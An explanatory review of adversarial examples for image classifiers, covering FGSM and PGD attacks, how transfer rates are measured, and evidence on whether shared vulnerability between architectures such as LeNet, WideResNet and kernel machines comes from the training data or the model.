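# Transfer of adversarial examples between network architectures, and whether the vulnerability comes from the data

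## Adversarial examples, the networks compared, and the question that transfer raises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong although a person would still give it the original label. The change is usually faint, and a computer finds it by calculating which pixels to brighten and which to darken. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they tested. Many of the images computed to fool one network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on entirely separate images. Researchers call this transfer, and it is harder to explain than the first finding.

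Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights, so different adversarial examples might fool them. If the same examples fool both, the cause is probably something the networks share, which could be the training data, the kind of model or the training method. Much of the work on separating these possible causes uses small images of digits and everyday objects, on which a researcher can train many models with little computation.

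### Losses, budgets and attacks

A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, x, and computes a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes.

Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the model gives the correct label y a high score. Each adjustment is based on the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the image x to raise the loss. An attack computed with full access to the target model is called a white-box attack.

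Without a limit, an attacker could replace the image with a different one, so every experiment sets a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Under the l-infinity norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the l2 norm, the change to the whole image, treated as one vector, may be no longer than ε. The two norms are easy to confuse and give very different numbers. On an image with 784 pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 in every pixel has an l2 length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest l2 change that produced a chosen wrong label, and reported its root mean square per pixel. Their typical figure of 0.06 for digit-recognition networks corresponds to an l2 length of about 1.7.

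Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced that slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses its sign because the l-infinity limit lets each pixel change by up to ε independently, and, to a linear approximation, the loss rises most when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that increases it. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the limit. A logistic regression (a linear classifier) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after FGSM with ε = 0.25, though people can still read such digits easily.

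For a curved decision boundary one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. For this reason, researchers treat PGD as a fair test of how much damage a small perturbation can do, at least among attacks that use gradients. The same paper used PGD in its defence, adversarial training, which lowers the loss on examples that an attack such as PGD has first made as hard as possible within the budget, instead of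 on the unmodified examples used in standard training.

### The datasets and the models

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a 28 × 28 grid of 784 grey values, nearly all close to black or white. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Its images are 32 × 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 numbers each, and vary far more in background, pose and lighting than MNIST's.

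LeNet is a family of small convolutional networks that Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories built between 1988 and 1998 to read digits. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so one filter can detect the same stroke wherever it occurs. The best-known version, LeNet-5, has six feature maps in its first layer and sixteen in a later one, with layers between them that shrink the image. It has about 60,000 trainable weights.

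WideResNet is the large network in these comparisons. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, started from an existing design in which each block adds a correction to its input and does not replace it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ, Wₗ)

The unchanged xₗ term is the skip connection, and it makes deep networks much easier to train. Zagoruyko and Komodakis then made the blocks wider. In the name WRN-28-10, 28 is the number of convolutional layers and 10 is the factor that multiplies the base number of channels, so the three stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels, compared with 16, 32 and 64 in the thin version. The network has 36.5 million weights, about 600 times as many as LeNet-5, and in 2016 it misclassified 4.17% of CIFAR-10 test images.

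For all the difference in size, LeNet and WideResNet are relatives. Both slide filters over the image, and both learn their filters by gradient descent from a random start. A kernel machine is a more distant comparison. It scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a training image, K is a similarity function fixed in advance, and training sets only the coefficients αᵢ. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. There are no layers or learned filters. With the usual losses, the result doesn't depend on the starting point, because the training problem has one best solution and any competent solver finds it. The score still has a gradient with respect to x, so FGSM and PGD work on it unchanged. The neural tangent kernel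 describes how a very wide network learns, which makes some kernel machines useful stand-ins for networks.

### What a transfer rate counts

An attacker computes the perturbation on the source model and then tries it on a different model, the target. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source that also fool the target. This definition is ambiguous, because the rate depends on which examples are counted in the total.

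Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images. Of these, 800 fool the source network, and 560 of those also fool the target network. Another 40 fool only the target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, divide the number that fool both networks by the number that fool the source, which gives 560/800, or 70%. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide the number that fool the target by the number of perturbed images, which gives 600/1,000, or 60%.

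The choice can change how readers interpret a result. In tests by Wang and colleagues on larger photographs, FGSM fooled its source network 49.2% of the time and a target with another architecture 54.6% of the time. More examples fooled the target than the source, so 54.6% cannot be the share of examples that fooled the source and then also fooled the target. A ten-step version of the attack fooled the source 99.6% of the time but the same target only 36.5% of the time, so a stronger white-box attack can be a weaker transfer attack.

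A target's error rate on adversarial examples can also overstate transfer, because it includes mistakes the target would make without any perturbation. In the 2013 experiments, one heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.2% of its unperturbed training images. Its error on adversarial examples computed from a different linear classifier was 22.7%, so little of that figure reflects transfer.

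### Being vulnerable and being vulnerable in the same way

Why a model is vulnerable at all and why two models share a vulnerability are separate questions, but an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to both.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues explained the vulnerability of linear models by showing how tiny changes to many pixels add up. If the weights have average size m across n pixels, an FGSM step that changes each pixel by ε moves the score by εmn. With enough pixels, this changes the model's classification even when ε is tiny. The argument holds for almost any set of weights, so it cannot explain why a perturbation built from one set should disturb a model that has another. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of a network could amplify a small change, but noted that these bounds were not meant to explain transfer either.

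Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put the two questions into one formula. For a small l2 perturbation computed on the source, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the source's gradient and the target's)

The target is more vulnerable to attack in general when its gradient is longer. The cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients measures how much of that vulnerability an attack built on the source can exploit. In a white-box attack, the cosine is 1. Regularisation that smooths the target shortens its gradient, which weakens both white-box and transferred attacks even if the angle doesn't change.

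Many robustness results concern only the length of the perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares WRN-28-10 and LeNet-5 under white-box PGD attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the MNIST format, a budget of 8/255 per pixel cut WRN-28-10 from 93.57% accuracy to 0.02%, and LeNet-5 from 90.54% to 26.88%. On QMNIST, an extended version of the MNIST digits, the same budget left them at 98.31% and 96.42%. Both the dataset and the architecture affect how fragile a model is, but these figures don't show whether the two networks fail on the same perturbations.

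Two models can both be accurate but non-robust on the same task without being vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) shows this with an altered version of MNIST on which adversarial examples fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

### Two linear classifiers

The simplest case shows what successful transfer implies. Let two linear classifiers score an image x by w₁·x + b₁ and w₂·x + b₂, where both weight vectors have length 1. Each score is then just the distance from x to that classifier's decision boundary. Suppose the second classifier labels x correctly with a score of 0.5, its margin. An attacker who knows only the first classifier moves x a distance of 1 against w₁, the direction that lowers the first score fastest. The second score becomes

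0.5 − w₁·w₂ = 0.5 − cos(angle between w₁ and w₂)

The label flips only if the cosine exceeds 0.5, so the angle must be less than 60 degrees. In general, the attacker needs a perturbation whose length is 0.5 divided by the cosine.

Now suppose the two weight vectors are unrelated. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/28 for an MNIST image. The attacker would then need a perturbation of length 14, equivalent to shifting every pixel by half the range from black to white. Even this works only if the cosine is positive. Half of all random pairs have a negative cosine, in which case the perturbation makes the second classifier more confident. The chance that two random directions in 784 dimensions have a cosine above 0.5 is below 10⁻⁴².

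The result is similar under an l-infinity budget. With unrelated random weights and ε = 0.25, an FGSM step moves the first classifier's score by about 5.6 but the second's by about 0.25, which is too little to cross a margin of 0.5.

Experiments from 2013 on two small MNIST networks support the point about random directions. Random noise with a length of 2.8 caused no errors on the training images, while computed perturbations with a length of about 1.7 fooled the networks every time. So when perturbations of that size transfer from one model to another more often than random noise of equal length causes errors, the directions the two models are sensitive to must overlap. The overlap can be small, since a cosine of 0.1 is enough to cut the required length from 14 to 5. The comparison with noise matters because some images lie so close to the target model's boundary that almost any perturbation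 changes their classification. A network's gradient also changes direction from one image to the next, so the models may share directions only near a particular image.

Good accuracy does not guarantee transfer. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, draw two linear classifiers that both separate the same points, yet moving a point along either one's weight vector never changes the other's answer. On real digits, however, Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s learned similar weights.

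### Four places the shared directions could come from

Those two logistic regressions have a model class, a training method and a source of digits in common, so their agreement does not reveal which one produced it. To find out, an experimenter keeps the source model fixed and changes one thing about the target. If a single origin were responsible for everything, the results would look like this:

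| Origin of the weakness | Target has new random starting weights | Target has a new architecture | Target has a new training method | Target learns from data with different patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | Transfer vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Architecture or model class | Persists | Vanishes | Persists | Persists |
| Training method | Persists | Persists | Vanishes | Persists |
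| Data | Persists | Persists | Persists | Vanishes |

Early evidence counted against the idea that the vulnerability comes from a network's individual weights. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged their predictions. FGSM perturbations computed against the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against just one member gave it 87.9%. The attacked network was part of the ensemble and ε was large, but a quirk of one network in twelve could not have caused that many errors.

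"Different data" in the last column of the table can mean either new images with the same patterns or data with altered patterns or labels. Szegedy and colleagues used the first kind when they split MNIST into two halves of 30,000 images, as did Demontis and colleagues, who gave source and target 5,900 different images each of the digits 8 and 9. A new set of 8s, for example, still has the same loops. Transfer across such a split rules out a weakness that depends on which particular images were in the training set. The data explanation predicts this transfer, but testing that explanation requires data with altered patterns or labels. One version of the explanation attributes the vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on normal images but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse.

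The table also assumes that the vulnerability has a single origin, but data and learner can easily act together, because the data determine which directions are available and the learner determines which of them it uses. Suppose that two pixels each predict the label perfectly. A learner that prefers small weights spreads its weight evenly over both, while a learner that prefers few weights uses one pixel and ignores the other. The cosine between their weight vectors is 0.71, so by the arithmetic above a perturbation would transfer. Two learners that both prefer few weights might use different pixels, in which case the cosine is 0 and nothing transfers, even though they were trained on the same data and have the same preference. If one of the pixels were removed from the data, these two learners would agree completely.

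The first proposed explanation of transfer already had this form. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that networks trained by the methods of the day all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. In their account, the learning method makes the networks nearly linear, and the data determine which linear classifier they resemble. To check this, they computed adversarial examples on a deep MNIST network and looked at those that a second model also misclassified. A linear model chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network, whose scores fall off with distance much as a Gaussian kernel's do. They had predicted a gap in this direction. Some of the agreement would not require shared linearity, though, since a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0 to almost any reader. They concluded that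 linearity accounts for a significant part of transfer, but not all of it.

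## Measured transfer rates between architectures on MNIST and CIFAR

The 2014 comparison of wrong digits used only adversarial examples that had fooled both models, so it didn't measure how often an example fools both. Published rates for that range from almost zero to nearly 100%, even on MNIST. Much of the spread comes from how experimenters set up their tests.

### How to read a transfer table

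In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between six classifiers trained on MNIST, none of them convolutional. Three were linear and differed only in the strength λ of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input.

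For each classifier, they searched for the shortest perturbation that would make it misclassify each training image, then fed the perturbed images to the other five. In the table below, rows are sources and columns are targets. The cells give the percentage of images the target misclassified, and the lengths are l2 lengths with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Source | Length | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder |
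|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 1.7 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 2.8 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 3.9 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
| Network, 100 units | 1.6 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Network, 200 units | 1.8 | 38.2 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 2.4 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
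| Random noise | 2.8 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random noise | 8.4 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| No perturbation | 0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The diagonal is 100% because the search continued until every image fooled its source network. The transfer rates are therefore the same whether the denominator is all perturbed images or only those that fooled the source.

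A transfer rate means little without the baseline error rates at the bottom of its column. For the linear classifier with λ = 1, four of the five transfer rates are within 4 percentage points of the error on clean images. Small differences are also unreliable, since this classifier made fewer errors on images with the weaker noise than on clean ones.

The noise rows are most useful where the clean error is zero. The 200-unit network's perturbations, of length 1.8, made the 100-unit network misclassify 20.3% of the images. Noise of length 2.8 caused no errors in that network, and noise of length 8.4 caused an error rate of 5%, so the 20.3% reflects real transfer. In the other direction, the rate was only 6.6%, with perturbations almost as long. Nearly every later table shows a similar asymmetry.

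The table doesn't separate the effect of the source classifier from the effect of perturbation size. Perturbations from the linear classifier with λ = 1 fooled both networks almost half the time, which makes it look like the best source. But they were also more than twice as long as those from the networks, because this classifier was the hardest to fool.

### New training images and new layers

The same group also split MNIST into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network, with the same layers as one of the first two, on the other half. This time they perturbed test images. All three networks had about 2% error on the test images before perturbation.

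Transfer was weak with the shortest successful perturbations. The best pair reached 26.2% and the others between 5.1% and 8.2%, compared with about 2.4% for noise of similar length. When the researchers lengthened the perturbations to 2.8, the rates rose to 98% and 96% between the two networks that shared training images but had different layers. Between the two networks with the same layers but different images, they were 43% and 27%. When both differed, they were 22% and 50%. Noise of that length still caused an error rate below 3%.

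Changing the images therefore reduced transfer more than changing the layers did. Some of the shared weakness must have depended on which 30,000 images a network was trained on, though transfer remained far above the noise level. The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, because there was only one network of each kind and all were fully connected. The jump from 26.2% to 98% is more generally informative, because a minimal perturbation stops just past the source's decision boundary, and a target whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly.

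### Different learning techniques on the same digits

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared a convolutional network with four other types of model: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the classes), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training images.

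Papernot and colleagues first measured transfer between models of the same type. For each type, they split the training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images and trained one model on each. They attacked the networks and logistic regressions using FGSM with ε = 0.3, and tuned the attacks on every type so that nearly all of the 10,000 perturbed test images fooled the source model. They then counted how many adversarial examples made on one model also fooled another. The rate was above 94% for every pair of logistic regressions and at least 49% for every pair of convolutional networks. Adversarial examples transferred less often between support vector machines, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers. They suggested that the margin requirement might protect the support vector machines.

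They then trained one model per technique on all 50,000 training images and attacked across techniques, using ε = 0.25 for FGSM attacks. Perturbations computed on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The convolutional network was the hardest target, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source, and the tree was the easiest, with rates between 47.20% and 89.29%. Letting all five models vote gave limited protection, since the logistic regression's perturbations still fooled the vote 44.14% of the time.

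These results are good evidence that transfer does not require two neural networks, but the individual cells are hard to compare. The perturbations made on the decision tree were about eleven times smaller than the others, measured by the total change across all pixels, because the attack on trees had no setting for size. A low transfer rate from the tree to the network may only reflect this difference in size. The paper also defines transfer as a change in the target's answer, but its experiments count wrong answers, including those the target would have given without the perturbation.

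In the same work, the researchers used 800 queries to train a logistic regression to copy the labels returned by classification services run by Amazon and Google. Perturbations made using the logistic regression fooled Amazon's service 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time. Transfer is easier from a model that has learned to imitate its target than between two models trained independently.

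### Depth, width and the direction of transfer

Later experiments examined which properties of a network make it a good source or a resistant target. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained fully connected MNIST networks with zero, two, four and eight hidden layers and attacked each with FGSM at ε = 40/255. They measured success as the share of all perturbed images that the target misclassified. Perturbations from the network without hidden layers succeeded 63% to 64% of the time on the other networks. The rate fell to 48% to 53% when the source had two hidden layers, 43% to 47% with four, and 29% to 31% with eight.

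The choice of target made little difference. The network without hidden layers was always the easiest target by a few points, perhaps because it misclassified more images even without perturbation. The paper reports test accuracy above 98% for every network, which is hard to believe for a purely linear classifier, since the best linear classifier in the 2013 table misclassified 7.4% of test images.

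The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made with FGSM at ε = 10/255 on ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, had success rates of 64.0% to 71.6% against deeper residual networks and a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Examples made on ResNet-56 had a success rate of 66.2% against ResNet-20 but only 40.3% against the DenseNet. Wu and colleagues concluded that a good source model is accurate but not too large.

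The tables that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 suggest the opposite effect of network size. They compared a thin residual network on CIFAR-10 with a version ten times as wide, which has as many filters per stage as WRN-28-10. The source and target networks always started from different random weights, even when they shared an architecture. The table below gives the target's remaining accuracy at ε = 8/255 for networks with standard training, so a lower number means stronger transfer.

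| Target | No perturbation | FGSM from thin source | FGSM from wide source | PGD from thin source | PGD from wide source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 92.7% | 32.9% | 27.6% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| Wide | 95.2% | 34.9% | 21.3% | 10.9% | 0.0% |

In every comparison, adversarial examples from the wide network transferred better. Depth and width both add capacity, but they evidently affect a network's perturbations differently, so it is too broad to conclude that examples from larger models transfer worse.

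Mądry and colleagues concluded that capacity reduces transfer, but their results for standard networks barely support this. Against perturbations from the thin source, the wide target was 2.0 and 4.3 points more accurate than the thin one, but it was already 2.5 points more accurate on unperturbed images. Against perturbations from the wide source, the wide target was less accurate than the thin one. The evidence for their conclusion comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks in the same experiment. On MNIST, they trained pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in starting weights. Doubling the number of filters made transferred attacks at ε = 0.3 only slightly less effective.

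On CIFAR-10, a white-box PGD attack reduced the wide network's accuracy to 4.1%, while examples computed with the same attack on a separately trained copy reduced it to 0%. White-box attacks are usually stronger, but they search for adversarial examples and may not find the most effective ones. In this case, the search on the copy found better ones.

Wu and colleagues pointed out that similarity between decision boundaries cannot alone explain why attacks transfer better in one direction, because if model A's boundary resembles B's, then B's resembles A's equally. Their clearest example comes from larger photographs. A five-step attack computed on a DenseNet fooled VGG-13, a plain stack of convolutional layers, 58.7% of the time, while the reverse attack succeeded 15.9% of the time. Errors on the unmodified images cannot account for this gap, because they kept only images that every model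 classified correctly.

In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same in both directions, but the length of the target's gradient is not, so transfer rates can differ by direction. If success rates were roughly proportional to the product of the cosine and this length, dividing a rate by its reverse would cancel the cosine and leave the ratio of the two networks' sensitivities. For the MNIST networks with eight and with no hidden layers, this gives 64.4/31.2, or 2.1. Going through the two-layer network gives (62.9/52.9) × (49.4/29.2), or 2.0. These results fit a symmetric similarity combined with deeper networks that are easier to disturb, but they would fit equally well if deep networks were worse sources for every target, so the rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

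### LeNet and large networks

No published study appears to have measured transfer between LeNet and WideResNet in either direction. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* tests both networks but attacks each one directly. Recent work on transfer from small models to large ones uses newer architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, uses compact source models such as MobileNetV2 and a small vision transformer.

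On CIFAR, a 2018 study by Wu and colleagues measured transfer between LeNet, ResNet-20 and a DenseNet at ε = 10/255. FGSM perturbations from LeNet succeeded against ResNet-20 in 29.0% of cases, and those from ResNet-20 succeeded against LeNet in 25.4%. Between ResNet-20 and the DenseNet, the rates were about 72% in each direction.

LeNet and ResNet-20 had similar error rates on adversarial examples made for each other, but LeNet already misclassified 23.1% of unperturbed test images, compared with 7.6% for ResNet-20. The paper describes no screening of the CIFAR-10 images. If there was none, the attack added about 21 points of error on ResNet-20 but only about 2 on LeNet. A five-step attack gave nearly the same result, with error rates of 30.8% on ResNet-20 and 24.9% on LeNet. There was no noise baseline, so some of the 21 points might come from the size of the perturbation alone.

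Wu and colleagues attributed LeNet's weakness as a source of transferable adversarial examples to its low accuracy. This is plausible, but LeNet also differs from the other two models in architecture, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. MNIST would allow a cleaner test. On QMNIST, LeNet-5 is 98.91% accurate and WRN-28-10 is 99.46% accurate, so accuracy could explain little of any difference in transfer.

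*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) is one other two-way comparison, on a different task. It tested LeNet and ResNet-18 as image-search models on Fashion-MNIST. The attack was meant to raise chosen images from the middle of a ranking, the 50% mark, towards the top. With white-box access, it moved them to 16.0% on LeNet and 1.7% on ResNet-18. When transferred between the two models, it had a much smaller effect, moving them only to 44.3% in one direction and 39.2% in the other.

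### From a network to hand-designed features

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that receive a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) instead of pixels. HOG divides an image into small cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. These classifiers are a harder test of transfer because HOG is designed by hand and uses no learned filters, and its coarse summary might be expected to discard a faint perturbation.

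The source network was VGG16, a 16-layer relative of VGG-13, and the targets included nearest neighbours, a decision tree, and support vector machines (SVMs) with linear and Gaussian kernels. In the basic HOG setting at ε = 4/255, FGSM images cut the Gaussian SVM's accuracy from 74.3% to 31.0% and the linear SVM's from 42.0% to 27.4%. With ten-step PGD, their accuracies were 43.2% and 32.5%. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting.

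These drops probably exaggerate the transfer, because Hsain and colleagues measured them on the training images, which the classifiers had partly memorised. After FGSM, the kernel machine was 31.0% accurate on these images and the nearest-neighbour classifier 30.4%, close to their cross-validation accuracies of 33.4% and 26.9% on images held out from training. A perturbation could lower accuracy this much just by making an image differ from the memorised version. Random noise might do the same, but Hsain and colleagues did not test it.

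The linear machine is better evidence because its accuracy was almost the same on training images (42.0%) as in cross-validation (41.3%), so memorisation can explain little of its fall to 27.4%. At ε = 8/255, the kernel machine dropped to 13.2%, far below its accuracy on held-out images. Some of the perturbation therefore seems to get through HOG, but it is unclear how much of it is adversarial and how much is ordinary damage to the edges.

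FGSM's advantage over PGD is surprising given the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose PGD perturbations transferred much better than FGSM's. Which attack transfers better seems to depend on how similar the two models are. In the photograph experiments of Wu and colleagues, the five-step attack beat FGSM by 90.7% to 58.8% between VGG-13 and VGG-16, but lost by 26.8% to 35.5% from VGG-13 to ResNet-18. More steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model's gradients, and a similar model shares more of the details of those gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) describes this as overfitting to the source, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data.

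Overfitting may explain only part of the HOG result. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while PGD can leave many pixels short of that limit. Their perturbations can therefore differ in l2 length under the same l-infinity budget, and the longer perturbation disturbs more edges. Comparing each attack with noise of the same l2 length would separate this effect from overfitting.

### Separating architecture from training data

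In most of these experiments, several things differ between source and target at once. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira varied them systematically in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), though on a different task. They trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated ones, combining six backbones (the main architecture of a network), two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images.

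They made adversarial examples from 2,000 manipulated images on every detector, with ε = 8/255, and tested them on all the others. The transfer rate counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so its existing errors don't count as successful transfers. To estimate the effect of a shared backbone, they compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones, holding the pretraining and training data of both source and target fixed. They estimated the effects of the other factors in the same way.

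The adversarial examples came from two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks. Most follow the source model's gradients, and one only queries its outputs. CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The figures are the increase in transfer rate, in percentage points, when the source and target share the property.

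| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight effects were statistically significant, but their order depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, architecture mattered most and training data hardly at all, while with CW-EOT, training data mattered more than the backbone. This may be because a perturbation that survives rotation and noise cannot depend on fine details of the source model, so it is more closely tied to patterns in the images. Mamede and colleagues measured neither gradients nor internal representations, so this is a guess.

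These results have two limitations as evidence about the source of the vulnerability. Two models with the same backbone and pretraining probably also began fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights, so part of the backbone effect may come from those weights rather than the architecture. Each of the 60 combinations was also trained only once, so the effect of chance is unknown. The data sets contained different kinds of manipulation, such as swapped faces and wholly synthetic ones, which makes the comparison closer to a change in the patterns than the 2013 split of MNIST was.

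### Why a low transfer rate does not show robustness

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 67.6% against PGD perturbations transferred from a thin standard network, but 0.0% against both a white-box PGD attack with the same budget and a PGD attack transferred from another network trained in the same way. The first figure was higher because the thin network was a poor source of attacks, not because the wide network was robust.

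*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had a similar outcome on a larger scale. Its defence, which trains a network on perturbations transferred from other models, produced the winner of the first round of a 2017 defence competition, but more elaborate transfer attacks later lowered the accuracy of its models considerably.

Even with the source, target and budget fixed, the transfer rate depends on how well the attacker uses the source. Wu and colleagues averaged the source's gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image before taking the FGSM step. With ResNet-20 as the source and the DenseNet as the target, this raised the transfer rate from 71.6% to 90.0%.

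In a 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that the transfer rate between two networks can vary widely with the attack. They reran many published attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50 as the source and ε = 16/255. An attack that searches for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where small shifts change it less, succeeded against VGG-16 87.8% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the plain ten-step attack. Someone who saw only the lower figure might have concluded that the two networks have mostly different weaknesses.

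Testing under common conditions also showed that some comparisons in earlier work were weak. Adding momentum to the ten-step attack, so that each step keeps part of the previous direction, gave an average success rate of 38.3% across the 13 models and defences in the benchmark. Several newer methods did worse, including three that averaged between 31.4% and 36.3%. When a paper tests a new attack against a weak baseline, or with different sources and budgets, the reported improvement may come from the comparison rather than the method.

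The choice of source matters at least as much. Averaged over all possible sources, the attacks on deepfake detectors succeeded only 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues then chose the most damaging perturbation for each image from any source and either attack, excluding sources that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated training images. The average success rate rose to 64.48%, so most images had an adversarial example that transferred from a dissimilar model. This is an upper bound for that set of sources and attacks, because an attacker would need feedback from the target to pick the best perturbation for each image.

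## Whether different models share the same adversarial directions

A transfer rate measures how often one perturbation per image fools two models, but not how many other perturbations would have worked or how close the failed ones came. Some researchers have therefore measured the whole set of directions in which a small step away from an image changes a model's answer.

### Counting adversarial directions

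In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for as many adversarial directions as possible around each image, requiring them all to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Without this requirement, the count would mean little, because tilting a successful perturbation by a fraction of a degree usually gives another one.

Their method uses a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the source model's loss at an image, and suppose the loss must rise by γ before the model gets the image wrong. A perturbation r raises the loss by about r·g, so each perturbation needs r·g ≥ γ and a length of at most ε. The largest number of orthogonal perturbations that can all satisfy this is

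k = (ε‖g‖ / γ)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixels. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, since the squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If every direction needs a cosine of at least γ/(ε‖g‖), there is room for only k of them. The best arrangement spaces them evenly around the gradient, like the ribs of an umbrella around its stick. With 25 directions, each has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, an angle of about 78 degrees.

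Tramèr and colleagues applied this to two fully connected MNIST networks with an l2 budget of 5, about three times the length of the shortest successful perturbations from 2013. They found an average of 44.28 orthogonal perturbations per image that fooled the source network. Of these, 24.87 (56%) also fooled the deeper target network, which is where their estimate of about 25 dimensions comes from. For two convolutional networks, only 2.24 of the 15.18 directions that fooled the source (15%) transferred.

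Random mixtures of the directions worked better than these fractions suggest, fooling the fully connected target 89% of the time and the convolutional target 63% of the time. Mixing the directions with positive weights gives a result closer to the central direction they surround, so a mixture can be a stronger attack than any of its parts.

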